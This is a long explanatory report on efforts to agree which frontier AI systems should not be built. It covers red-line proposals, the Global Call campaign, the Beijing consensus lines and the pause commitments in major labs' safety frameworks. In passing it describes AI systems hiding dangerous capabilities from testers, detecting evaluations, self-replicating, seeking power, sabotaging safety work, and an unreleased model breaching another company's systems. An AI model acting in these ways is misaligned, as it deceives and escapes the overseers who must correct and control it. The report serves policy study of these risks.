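# Agreeing on which advanced AI systems should and should not be built

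## What does it mean to agree that an AI system should not be built?

An agreement not to build certain AI systems would limit what developers may create, whereas most AI rules so far limit how people may use finished products. AI researchers, campaigners and some politicians have urged companies and governments to agree on such limits, which they usually call red lines. Nobody may cross a red line, whatever the expected benefit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, whose drafters treated some risks as intolerable in themselves rather than as something to manage.

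The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build the best-known ones. What an agreement would forbid these companies to do depends a good deal on when in a model's development it applies.

### From raw data to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense amount of data from across the internet. In pre-training, they feed the data to a neural network and adjust its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, until it has learned broad patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The size of the run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured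 in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers then refine the model in post-training, testing it repeatedly along the way. Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones.

At the fourth stage, system integration, developers join the model to other software, such as a chat window, filters, web access and memory. With the right tools, the model becomes an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human direction. Developers then deploy the system, either inside the company or to outside customers, and continue to monitor and update it.

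A limit can apply at any of these stages. Developers can filter weapons-related material out of the training data. A regulator could cap training compute, which a developer can estimate before the run starts. But as algorithms become more efficient, a given ability needs less compute, so a fixed cap allows increasingly capable systems. This problem was raised at a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, which The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises. Developers can also delay post-training. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). At integration, a rule can deny an agent access to money or to the machines it runs on. At release, a company can withhold a model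 or offer it only through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut people off. It loses that control with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because nobody can recall the copies.

Internal use is the stage outsiders see least. Companies run their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before public release, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes, and they increasingly use those models for AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public generally lack basic visibility into this use. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI ask developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them, which falls far short of prohibiting it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that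 the word "deploy" in legal texts can in most cases cover use inside the company.

A development limit is a rule against creating a system at all, as distinct from a rule on releasing or using it. The clearest argument for one is that a system can cause harm before release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A ban on releasing dangerous models would not have prevented the breach. Tighter containment during testing, one of the remedies OpenAI chose, might have, however, which weakens the argument for a development limit.

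### Uses, behaviours and things that may not exist

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, sorts its examples into uses (what people may do with AI) and behaviours (what an AI system must never do). *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, illustrates the difference with surveillance. Under a use limit, a city may not run mass surveillance with AI, even though its software may be able to. Under a behaviour limit, the developer must build the software so that it will not monitor the street, even when a user asks for help with something legitimate, such as home security.

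In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors expect authorities to enforce use limits mostly after the fact, through penalties, and behaviour limits partly in advance, through design requirements. The argument for acting in advance is that a fine cannot undo a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system.

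Development limits fit awkwardly into this scheme. The campaign lists two of them under behaviours, one on developing systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and one on developing systems that people cannot immediately terminate once they lose meaningful control. Both concern a system's properties, regardless of how it behaves. If a model could copy itself but never does, it breaks no rule about behaviour, but its existence can still violate a development limit.

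Small differences in wording matter here, because a ban on deploying or releasing a system would still let a company build it and keep it. On the same list, the entry on weapons of mass destruction would prohibit the *deployment* of systems that help people make them, and the entry on hacking agents would prohibit their "uncontrolled release". Participants in London wanted to bar systems with superhuman powers of persuasion from public release.

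Lawmakers have more experience banning uses of AI than banning capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the prohibitions in these jurisdictions mostly cover uses of general-purpose AI and rarely its capabilities. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law.

### Four ways to forbid the same agent

A development limit has to specify which systems it forbids. It can define them by their capability, their design, the process that produces them, or the absence of proof that they are safe. These four approaches lead to different results.

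An agent that can do AI research unaided reads the literature, forms a hypothesis, writes the code, runs the experiments and finds a better way to train models. People worry that such an agent could start recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round. They fear this could lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

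**By capability.** A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards or a halt when a model reaches it. Companies set these thresholds in published policies called safety frameworks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must not deploy a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

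OpenAI defines the Critical level for self-improvement as either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generational leap between models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. It pledged to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic set a lower threshold, which calls for stronger safeguards once a model can fully automate entry-level AI research work. If the agent in the example does competent junior work, it crosses Anthropic's threshold but may well stay below OpenAI's. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that both of OpenAI's indicators respond too late.

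Testers can find out whether an AI system exceeds a capability limit only after much of it has been built. Their tests also tend to underestimate what it can do. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, note that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and that some models can now detect when they are being tested. Developers are therefore often unable to exclude the possibility that a model exceeds the limit. When OpenAI assessed a new model's hacking ability in 2026, it concluded that it could not "rule out" the Critical level. Whoever writes a capability limit has to decide whether to treat a model as exceeding it when tests cannot rule that out.

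The forum post proposes halting at a point that is easier to measure, when the "time horizon" calculated by METR, an independent evaluation group, passes two months. The horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The post chooses two months because a good researcher needs about that long to write a paper for a leading conference, but it acknowledges that the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

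An agreement can prohibit AI systems by their design. Participants in London discussed an outright ban on systems that update their own weights while running, and a ban on giving advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them. Such rules would allow an agent that excels at research if it had fixed weights, a working off switch and no control over its servers, but would prohibit an agent that rewrites its own weights even if it were poor at research. The limit applies early, when engineers choose the training method or connect the tools, and an inspector could check much of it from code, architecture documents and access permissions.

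That is an advantage over capability tests, but the forbidden feature is only loosely related to the danger. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the abstract risk behind it. A capable agent might also get around a restriction on resources by persuading a person to obtain them.

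A **process limit** allows an agent to exist but forbids using it for a particular job. A company may own the agent and use it for chemistry, for example, but may not let it develop the company's next model without human authorisation. The limit applies to use inside the company, so evidence of compliance would have to come from the company's own records: which experiments the agent chose, what code it wrote, how much computing it used and who approved the results. Outsiders see little of this information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) criticises existing rules for touching on internal deployment without specifying what developers must disclose about it.

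AI already helps to train and improve AI, and this help is increasing gradually, so The Future Society's participants expected any cut-off to look arbitrary. A rule that requires "human authorisation" also leaves a gap, because a manager who approves a month of an AI agent's work with one signature has arguably complied.

**The system is banned by default until someone proves it safe.** A conditional prohibition is a ban that lapses once stated conditions, such as proof of safety, are met. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. Nobody may build the research agent until its developer presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The OECD essay compares this with nuclear power, where an operator must show that the probability of failure is extraordinarily low before starting the plant, even if the operator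 does not yet know how to design a plant that safe.

The essay says that developers of today's large language models probably cannot make such a case, because nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough. If so, the conditional ban on the agent would for now work as an unconditional ban. Critics of safety cases worry instead that an unsafe system could pass. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. The stage at which the developer must present its proof also matters. Before training, the agent does not exist, so the argument has to rest on prediction and on experience with weaker models. If the proof is due only before internal use, the developer has a system to test but has already taken the risk of making it.

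Strictly speaking, a conditional prohibition is not a red line, because it lets developers cross the line once they provide the required proof. Real policies mix these forms. OpenAI's pledge, for example, calls for a halt when a system reaches a certain capability and allows work to resume once safeguards are adequate.

### Opinion, pledge and law

A consensus on AI limits may mean a shared opinion among experts, a pledge among developers, or a binding rule. The Singapore Consensus is a shared expert opinion. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, describe it as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, sixteen developers voluntarily pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The European Union's AI Act is a binding rule that bans certain uses of AI.

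Expert agreement that a system should not be built does not by itself lead developers to pledge not to build it, mainly because developers have more to lose. A professor gives up very little by signing a statement, but a developer that halts may lose its position to one that continues, so it can believe everything in the statement and still refuse to stop alone. Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 fits this pattern. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to stop training a model at a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. One executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Commercial interest may also have played a part. Anthropic (2026) calls its framework voluntary, so the company was free to drop the pledge.

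A pledge also leaves the developer to judge whether it has reached the line. In July 2026, some safety experts argued that OpenAI might already have passed the Critical threshold for hacking, at which it had promised to halt, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (2026). By August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contained the promise.

A binding rule could hold rivals to the same limit, and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without one. But a legislature or treaty conference needs experts to agree on more than which risks are unacceptable. Workshops for the Global Call have repeatedly settled on the same six areas of unacceptable risk, including loss of control. Yet the AI researchers interviewed about autonomous AI research disagreed about whether red lines are an effective way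 to govern it. Two scientists can agree that loss of control is unacceptable while one wants to ban an AI research agent and the other only wants a person to approve its work. Lawmakers would have to choose between these policies and then find an authority able to enforce their choice.

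## What have AI scientists asked the world not to build?

AI scientists first asked developers to take care with the most dangerous systems, in a set of principles in 2017. In 2024, they published a list of red lines that asked developers not to build some systems. The best-known appeal since then has far more prominent signatories, but it does not specify which systems to forbid.

### The Asilomar principles

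In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published 23 principles from a conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers collected earlier proposals, surveyed the attendees, had small groups redraft the list, and kept only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported (Future of Life Institute, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar*, 2017). More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the principles (Future of Life Institute, *Asilomar AI Principles*, 2017), and leaders of AI labs also agreed to them (*What open letters have been written about AI safety?*).

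Under Principle 22, systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number must be "subject to strict safety and control measures". A lab may therefore build such a system if it keeps it under control, but the principle does not specify who judges whether the controls are strict enough. Principle 23 likewise permits superintelligence if its developers serve widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity. None of the 23 principles names an AI system that nobody should build. The closest they come to a prohibition is the statement that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided".

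Some signatories agreed on the wording of a principle but interpreted it differently. Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the principles, disliked the suggestion that superhuman AI might be close, because he thought it distracted from problems such as job losses. Another signatory, Roman Yampolskiy, took the same principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

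### Is it hopeless to ask people to stop?

In the following years, people who feared AI seldom asked anyone to stop building it, and many thought that asking would be futile. Katja Grace (2022) disputed that in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace, who surveys machine learning researchers, described acquaintances who thought they might design a benevolent superintelligence but considered it delusional to try to coordinate enough people to avoid building a dangerous one. The essay proposes no particular ban, but Grace counts one kind of conditional prohibition as slowing down, namely halting a category of work until people can be confident that it is safe.

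Grace first argues that restraint is common. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Few researchers anywhere pursue human cloning or human genetic modification, even though governments never explicitly coordinated to prevent either. A sceptic can reply that few of the technologies on Grace's list rewarded rivals as quickly as AI does.

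Coordination can also happen without a world treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, and this took no negotiation, because eating sand harms the person who does it. If advanced AI is as dangerous to its builders as some researchers believe, spreading good information about the danger could dissuade many developers from building it. Stigma could deter some of the others, as could national laws that resemble one another because governments have similar interests.

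The usual objection to slowing down is that a less careful rival will win. Grace answered with some simple games. Two players each own ten units of wealth and decide whether to build a weapon, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In this arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. In a second game, building by either player destroys everyone's wealth. In a third, it has a 50% chance of doing so. The table gives one player's average payoff.

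| Game | Builds alone | Both build | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | +9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Certain destruction | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% chance of destruction | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |

With a 50% chance of destruction, each player should do what the other does. Two players who can communicate and trust each other therefore have good reason to hold back.

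With these payoffs, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance that AI destroys humanity exceeds 45%, and building in response to a rival stops being worthwhile above 90%. Grace says the median machine learning researcher puts that chance at only 5–10%, which would return the players to an ordinary arms race. However, the game treats extinction as no worse than losing one's wealth to a rival, so anyone who thinks it is much worse should stop at lower odds. Grace acknowledges that the game's numbers are made up, so the game weakens the claim that AI must be an arms race without proving that it isn't one.

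Grace also built a more elaborate model in which the danger is only 7%. The rival spends everything on speed, and half of each player's safety work also benefits the other. Even then, the careful player does best by putting everything into safety and giving up any chance of finishing first, because that makes the rival's system considerably safer. This result depends heavily on the rival using the safety research.

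### The six-month pause

Three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the labs did not act quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

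The proposed pause would have limited development at the training stage, and it could have ended after six months. Companies could have kept selling existing systems and continued other AI research, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The limit was loosely defined. The letter referred to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but the FAQs referred to models "larger than GPT-4", and a smaller model can be more powerful than a larger one. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size secret, so a rival could not have known exactly where a limit on size lay.

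About 1,100 people signed the open letter within days, and the total later passed 31,000. Fortune (2023) reported that early signatories included Elon Musk and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Stuart Russell also signed. The Decoder counted three DeepMind researchers and nobody from OpenAI among the first signatories.

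No pause followed, and labs went on to build models substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement included no request that they stop any of their work.

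### The five lines from Beijing

The first detailed list of forbidden systems came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Safe AI Forum hosted the second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Zhang HongJiang and Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy also attended, as did the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield.

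IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five red lines and describes the list as incomplete. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what may be built, because they state what no system should be "able to" do.

The Beijing line on **replication or improvement** rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it rules out an agent that could train its own successor unaided. The Global Call later offered a less strict version as an example, which requires human authorisation but not assistance.

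On **power seeking**, the statement says that no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". This restricts only conduct, so a developer could build a system capable of doing this as long as the system did not do it. What the rule prohibits depends almost entirely on the meaning of "unduly". The OECD site's essay, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, asks whether a persuasive answer would count, or an attempt to obtain more computing power for a user's harmless goal. The essay predicts that self-replication will be easier to define because it involves identifiable actions.

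The **weapons** line excludes systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or that violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. It applies to an ordinary chatbot as much as to an agent, because it concerns how much the system helps a person. Testers would have to compare what someone can do with and without the model, and the result would depend on whether that person was a novice or a trained biologist.

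Under the line on **cyberattacks**, no system should be able to autonomously carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This would rule out a tool built for defence if it could also carry out such attacks. Read literally, the line may already forbid some existing models, such as the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face.

The **deception** line bars any system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four. It protects those lines because a model that hid its hacking skills during testing would otherwise pass. But it is the hardest of the five to check, because a tester who finds no deception can't be sure whether the model is honest or is hiding its deception well.

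The scientists also proposed that governments enforce the lines by immediately requiring developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Governments would then know what was being built and could stem the spread of dangerous models. National regulators would adopt common requirements. An international audit would check each country's rules against the global standard, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. The scientists also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

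Restricting market access is the most interesting of these proposals because it addresses the fear of losing ground to a less careful rival. A country that allowed forbidden systems would lose customers abroad. But the threat works only if the large markets take part, and the two largest, the United States and China, are also home to the leading developers.

On the second day, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), but this did not commit them to anything.

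*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes the group's meeting in Venice six months later, held to work out how to stop anyone from crossing the Beijing lines. The resulting text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), deals with institutions rather than new prohibitions. It calls for international agreements on emergencies, a framework under which developers would give stronger assurances of safety, and independent research into how to verify those assurances. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprinted the statement's warning that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time". In Shanghai in July 2025, participants in the dialogues returned to red lines. They asked for lines that outsiders could verify and that took account of a system's inclination to do something as well as its ability.

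### The Global Call and its deadline

On 22 September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, a much broader group launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society run the campaign. More than 200 people signed at the start, and over 300 prominent figures have now signed, including former heads of state and 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that many of the scientists had also signed the Beijing statement, including Huang Tiejun and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

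Several signatories hold senior posts at the companies that an agreement would restrict. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder; Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind; and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The chief executives of the three companies did not sign, as Transformer pointed out. An employee's signature expresses a personal opinion and does not bind the employer. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as an organisation, but it endorsed a request to governments and made no promise about its own models.

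The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines and have them working "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The campaign's own plan was less ambitious, and would have brought governments only to the start of treaty talks by then, even if every step had succeeded. It suggested that states endorse some initial lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and refine them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

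Governments are not going to meet the campaign's deadline. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Two days later the campaign's organisers were still asking governments to open negotiations. The Paris Call, which six countries and ten AI companies signed in November, contains no shared risk limits, and CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Later that month the UN Secretary-General asked countries to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*), a period that would end almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline.

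### What did the signatories agree to?

The text of the Global Call does not specify any red lines. The campaign lists examples on its website but says that it does not focus on endorsing any of them, and that scientists and diplomats will have to settle the definitions. Some people in the AI safety community have objected that this leaves the appeal without content. They argue that almost everyone favours good rules for AI, so a call for unspecified prohibitions attracts signatures from people who want quite different things and may disagree once someone proposes a specific rule.

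The critics add that the examples don't help much, because most lack a clear threshold for what is prohibited. A ban on AI that threatens many people's jobs could be written in the same form, and many signatories would presumably reject it.

The organisers have replied that they left the lines out on purpose. Even the core team was unsure how to word them and thought some wordings would do more harm than good. The organisers believed that including a specific line would probably have made the project fail. They avoided the word "extinction" for similar reasons, because they thought it would put off most of the heads of state. On the missing thresholds, they argue that regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants also choose somewhat arbitrary figures for an acceptable risk of disaster, and that having a threshold matters more than its exact value. A treaty could state the prohibition and leave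 a technical body to define it and update the definition.

This is a reasonable defence of the call as a way to start negotiations, but a weaker defence of the claims people have made for it. At an event during the same UN session, the physicist Anthony Aguirre said that "certain systems should not be built or deployed" and that the call represented "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. The signatures show wide support for international limits, but they cannot show agreement about any particular system because the signatories were not asked about one. The Beijing statement is better evidence of such agreement, though from a much smaller group.

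A year after the launch, the organisers did choose a line, recursive self-improvement. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to limit it "until it can be done safely". Governments would turn the companies' own limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify, though the statement does not specify where that threshold should lie. An authority with enforcement powers would make developers show that their most capable systems are safe, including those they use only internally.

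Four days after publication, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it. Four days is too short to judge whether support shrinks once an appeal becomes specific, as the critics might conclude from these numbers. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence also specifies what it would prohibit, and it has more than 134,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute.

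## What have AI companies promised not to build?

AI companies have promised to halt work on a system under certain conditions, but each company sets those conditions itself. The leading Western developers have also kept the option to continue if a rival does. Their policies don't permanently ban any kind of system.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

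AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, sets out what a company's framework should contain. The company sets a threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions, and explains how it will keep its models below it. It may continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below the threshold. The company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no precautions can keep the risk below the threshold.

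This clause is a development limit, but each company sets the thresholds that determine what the clause forbids. Governments and other "trusted actors" may advise on them, but the company doesn't need outside approval. It may base a threshold on a model's abilities, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The clause could therefore require one company to stop developing a model while allowing another to continue developing an identical one.

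The companies also reserved the right to change their approach, as long as they publish the change and their reasons. The clause contains no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead. But because thresholds may reflect "other relevant risk factors", a company could argue that a rival's reckless model changes how much risk it should tolerate in its own.

### When would each company stop?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have the kind of framework they promised in Seoul. The frameworks differ in what would make a company stop work and in how much of its work would stop.

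Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, sets four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and responsibility to plausibly sabotage safety work or the training of their successors. The fourth covers AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research. The entry-level research threshold that Anthropic set in 2025 is no longer on the list.

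Anthropic does not promise to stop at any of these points. For each threshold, it lists what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it thinks that once AI can automate AI research, a developer should have to show that even malicious insiders with full access, including the chief executive, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe.

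The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about their own risks. It must then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

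The two commitments don't cover the case that most worries people who want an agreement, in which a less careful rival is close behind or already ahead. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, but it hasn't promised to.

Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. If the case for proceeding rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the decision. This check is useful because any developer could make that argument unless it were alone at the frontier.

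OpenAI makes a firmer promise in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which is to halt development at the "Critical" level. The promise covers biological and chemical weapons and hacking as well as AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or an appointee decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI may still relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. By August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, so this provision may not last.

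Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, last substantially revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for areas such as weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. Early-warning tests should alert the company before a model reaches one of these levels, so that it can prepare a response. The framework concentrates on release. Google DeepMind must review a safety case before it launches a model that has reached a critical level, and the 2025 revision extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Under the 2025 rules, a response may include pausing further development, but the company has not promised to do so. Internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review these decisions. The company also says that whether it follows its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

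| Company | What leads to a halt | Does the halt cover development? | Who decides | If a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | An automated-research model, if Anthropic clearly leads or all relevant competitors are demonstrably careful | Yes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | No commitment to delay |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A "Critical" capability without adequate safeguards | Yes; at "High", mainly deployment | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | May relax safeguards, with conditions |
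| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A critical capability that available safeguards cannot handle | Possibly | Internal governance bodies | May not follow its own protocols |

All three frameworks make some allowance for rivals, although OpenAI's has the most explicit conditions. None of them lets an outsider stop a training run.

### How the promises to pause changed

Anthropic's promise was once much simpler. In its first policy, from September 2023, the company said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. The campaign website *Do not accept* reproduces the passage. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic defined levels of capability in advance and attached safeguards to each. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, the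 company had to pause.

The early versions had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. From October 2024, the policy also allowed lower safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Pausing was still the default, and Anthropic had to invoke an exception to continue.

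Anthropic also loosened some of the triggers for stricter safeguards. In the 2023 policy, one trigger was an AI system's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic changed that trigger to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. It had concluded that self-replication, at the level it had first considered, did not warrant the stricter safeguards. In March 2024 the scientists in Beijing had put unauthorised self-replication first on their list of red lines.

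On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer included the general commitment to pause.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the rewrite. The first is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company stops and the others continue, those with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The second is that Anthropic found a fixed list of controls for future models too rigid, so it now prefers to specify what a developer would have to argue. Semafor quotes a board member who wanted to avoid "tying [ourselves]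 to the mast". After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

The argument about total risk is sound if rivals would build the same system anyway. A lone pause might then delay the danger only slightly, and it could leave the less careful companies in charge. Anthropic gave up its commitment because it expected to face this situation, although it wrote at the time that the situation had "not yet arisen."

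OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already moved in a similar direction. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, allowed further development only of models whose risk after safeguards was "High" or lower. The 2025 version kept a halt at the Critical level but let OpenAI relax safeguards in response to rivals. OpenAI reasoned that another company's unprotected model could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. Google DeepMind said in its May 2024 framework that if a model came close to a critical level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause work or take additional measures. In February 2025 it said only that a response plan might include a pause, and it made its protocols depend partly on the rest of the industry.

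*Do not accept* cites the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index, according to which four of the companies assessed had weakened or dropped promises to pause. The campaign's answer to the companies is that restraint is possible even between rivals. It notes that the United States and the Soviet Union, though bitter enemies, negotiated limits on nuclear weapons because both understood that a nuclear war was unwinnable. The comparison is a better argument for a treaty than for a pause by one company, since neither superpower disarmed alone.

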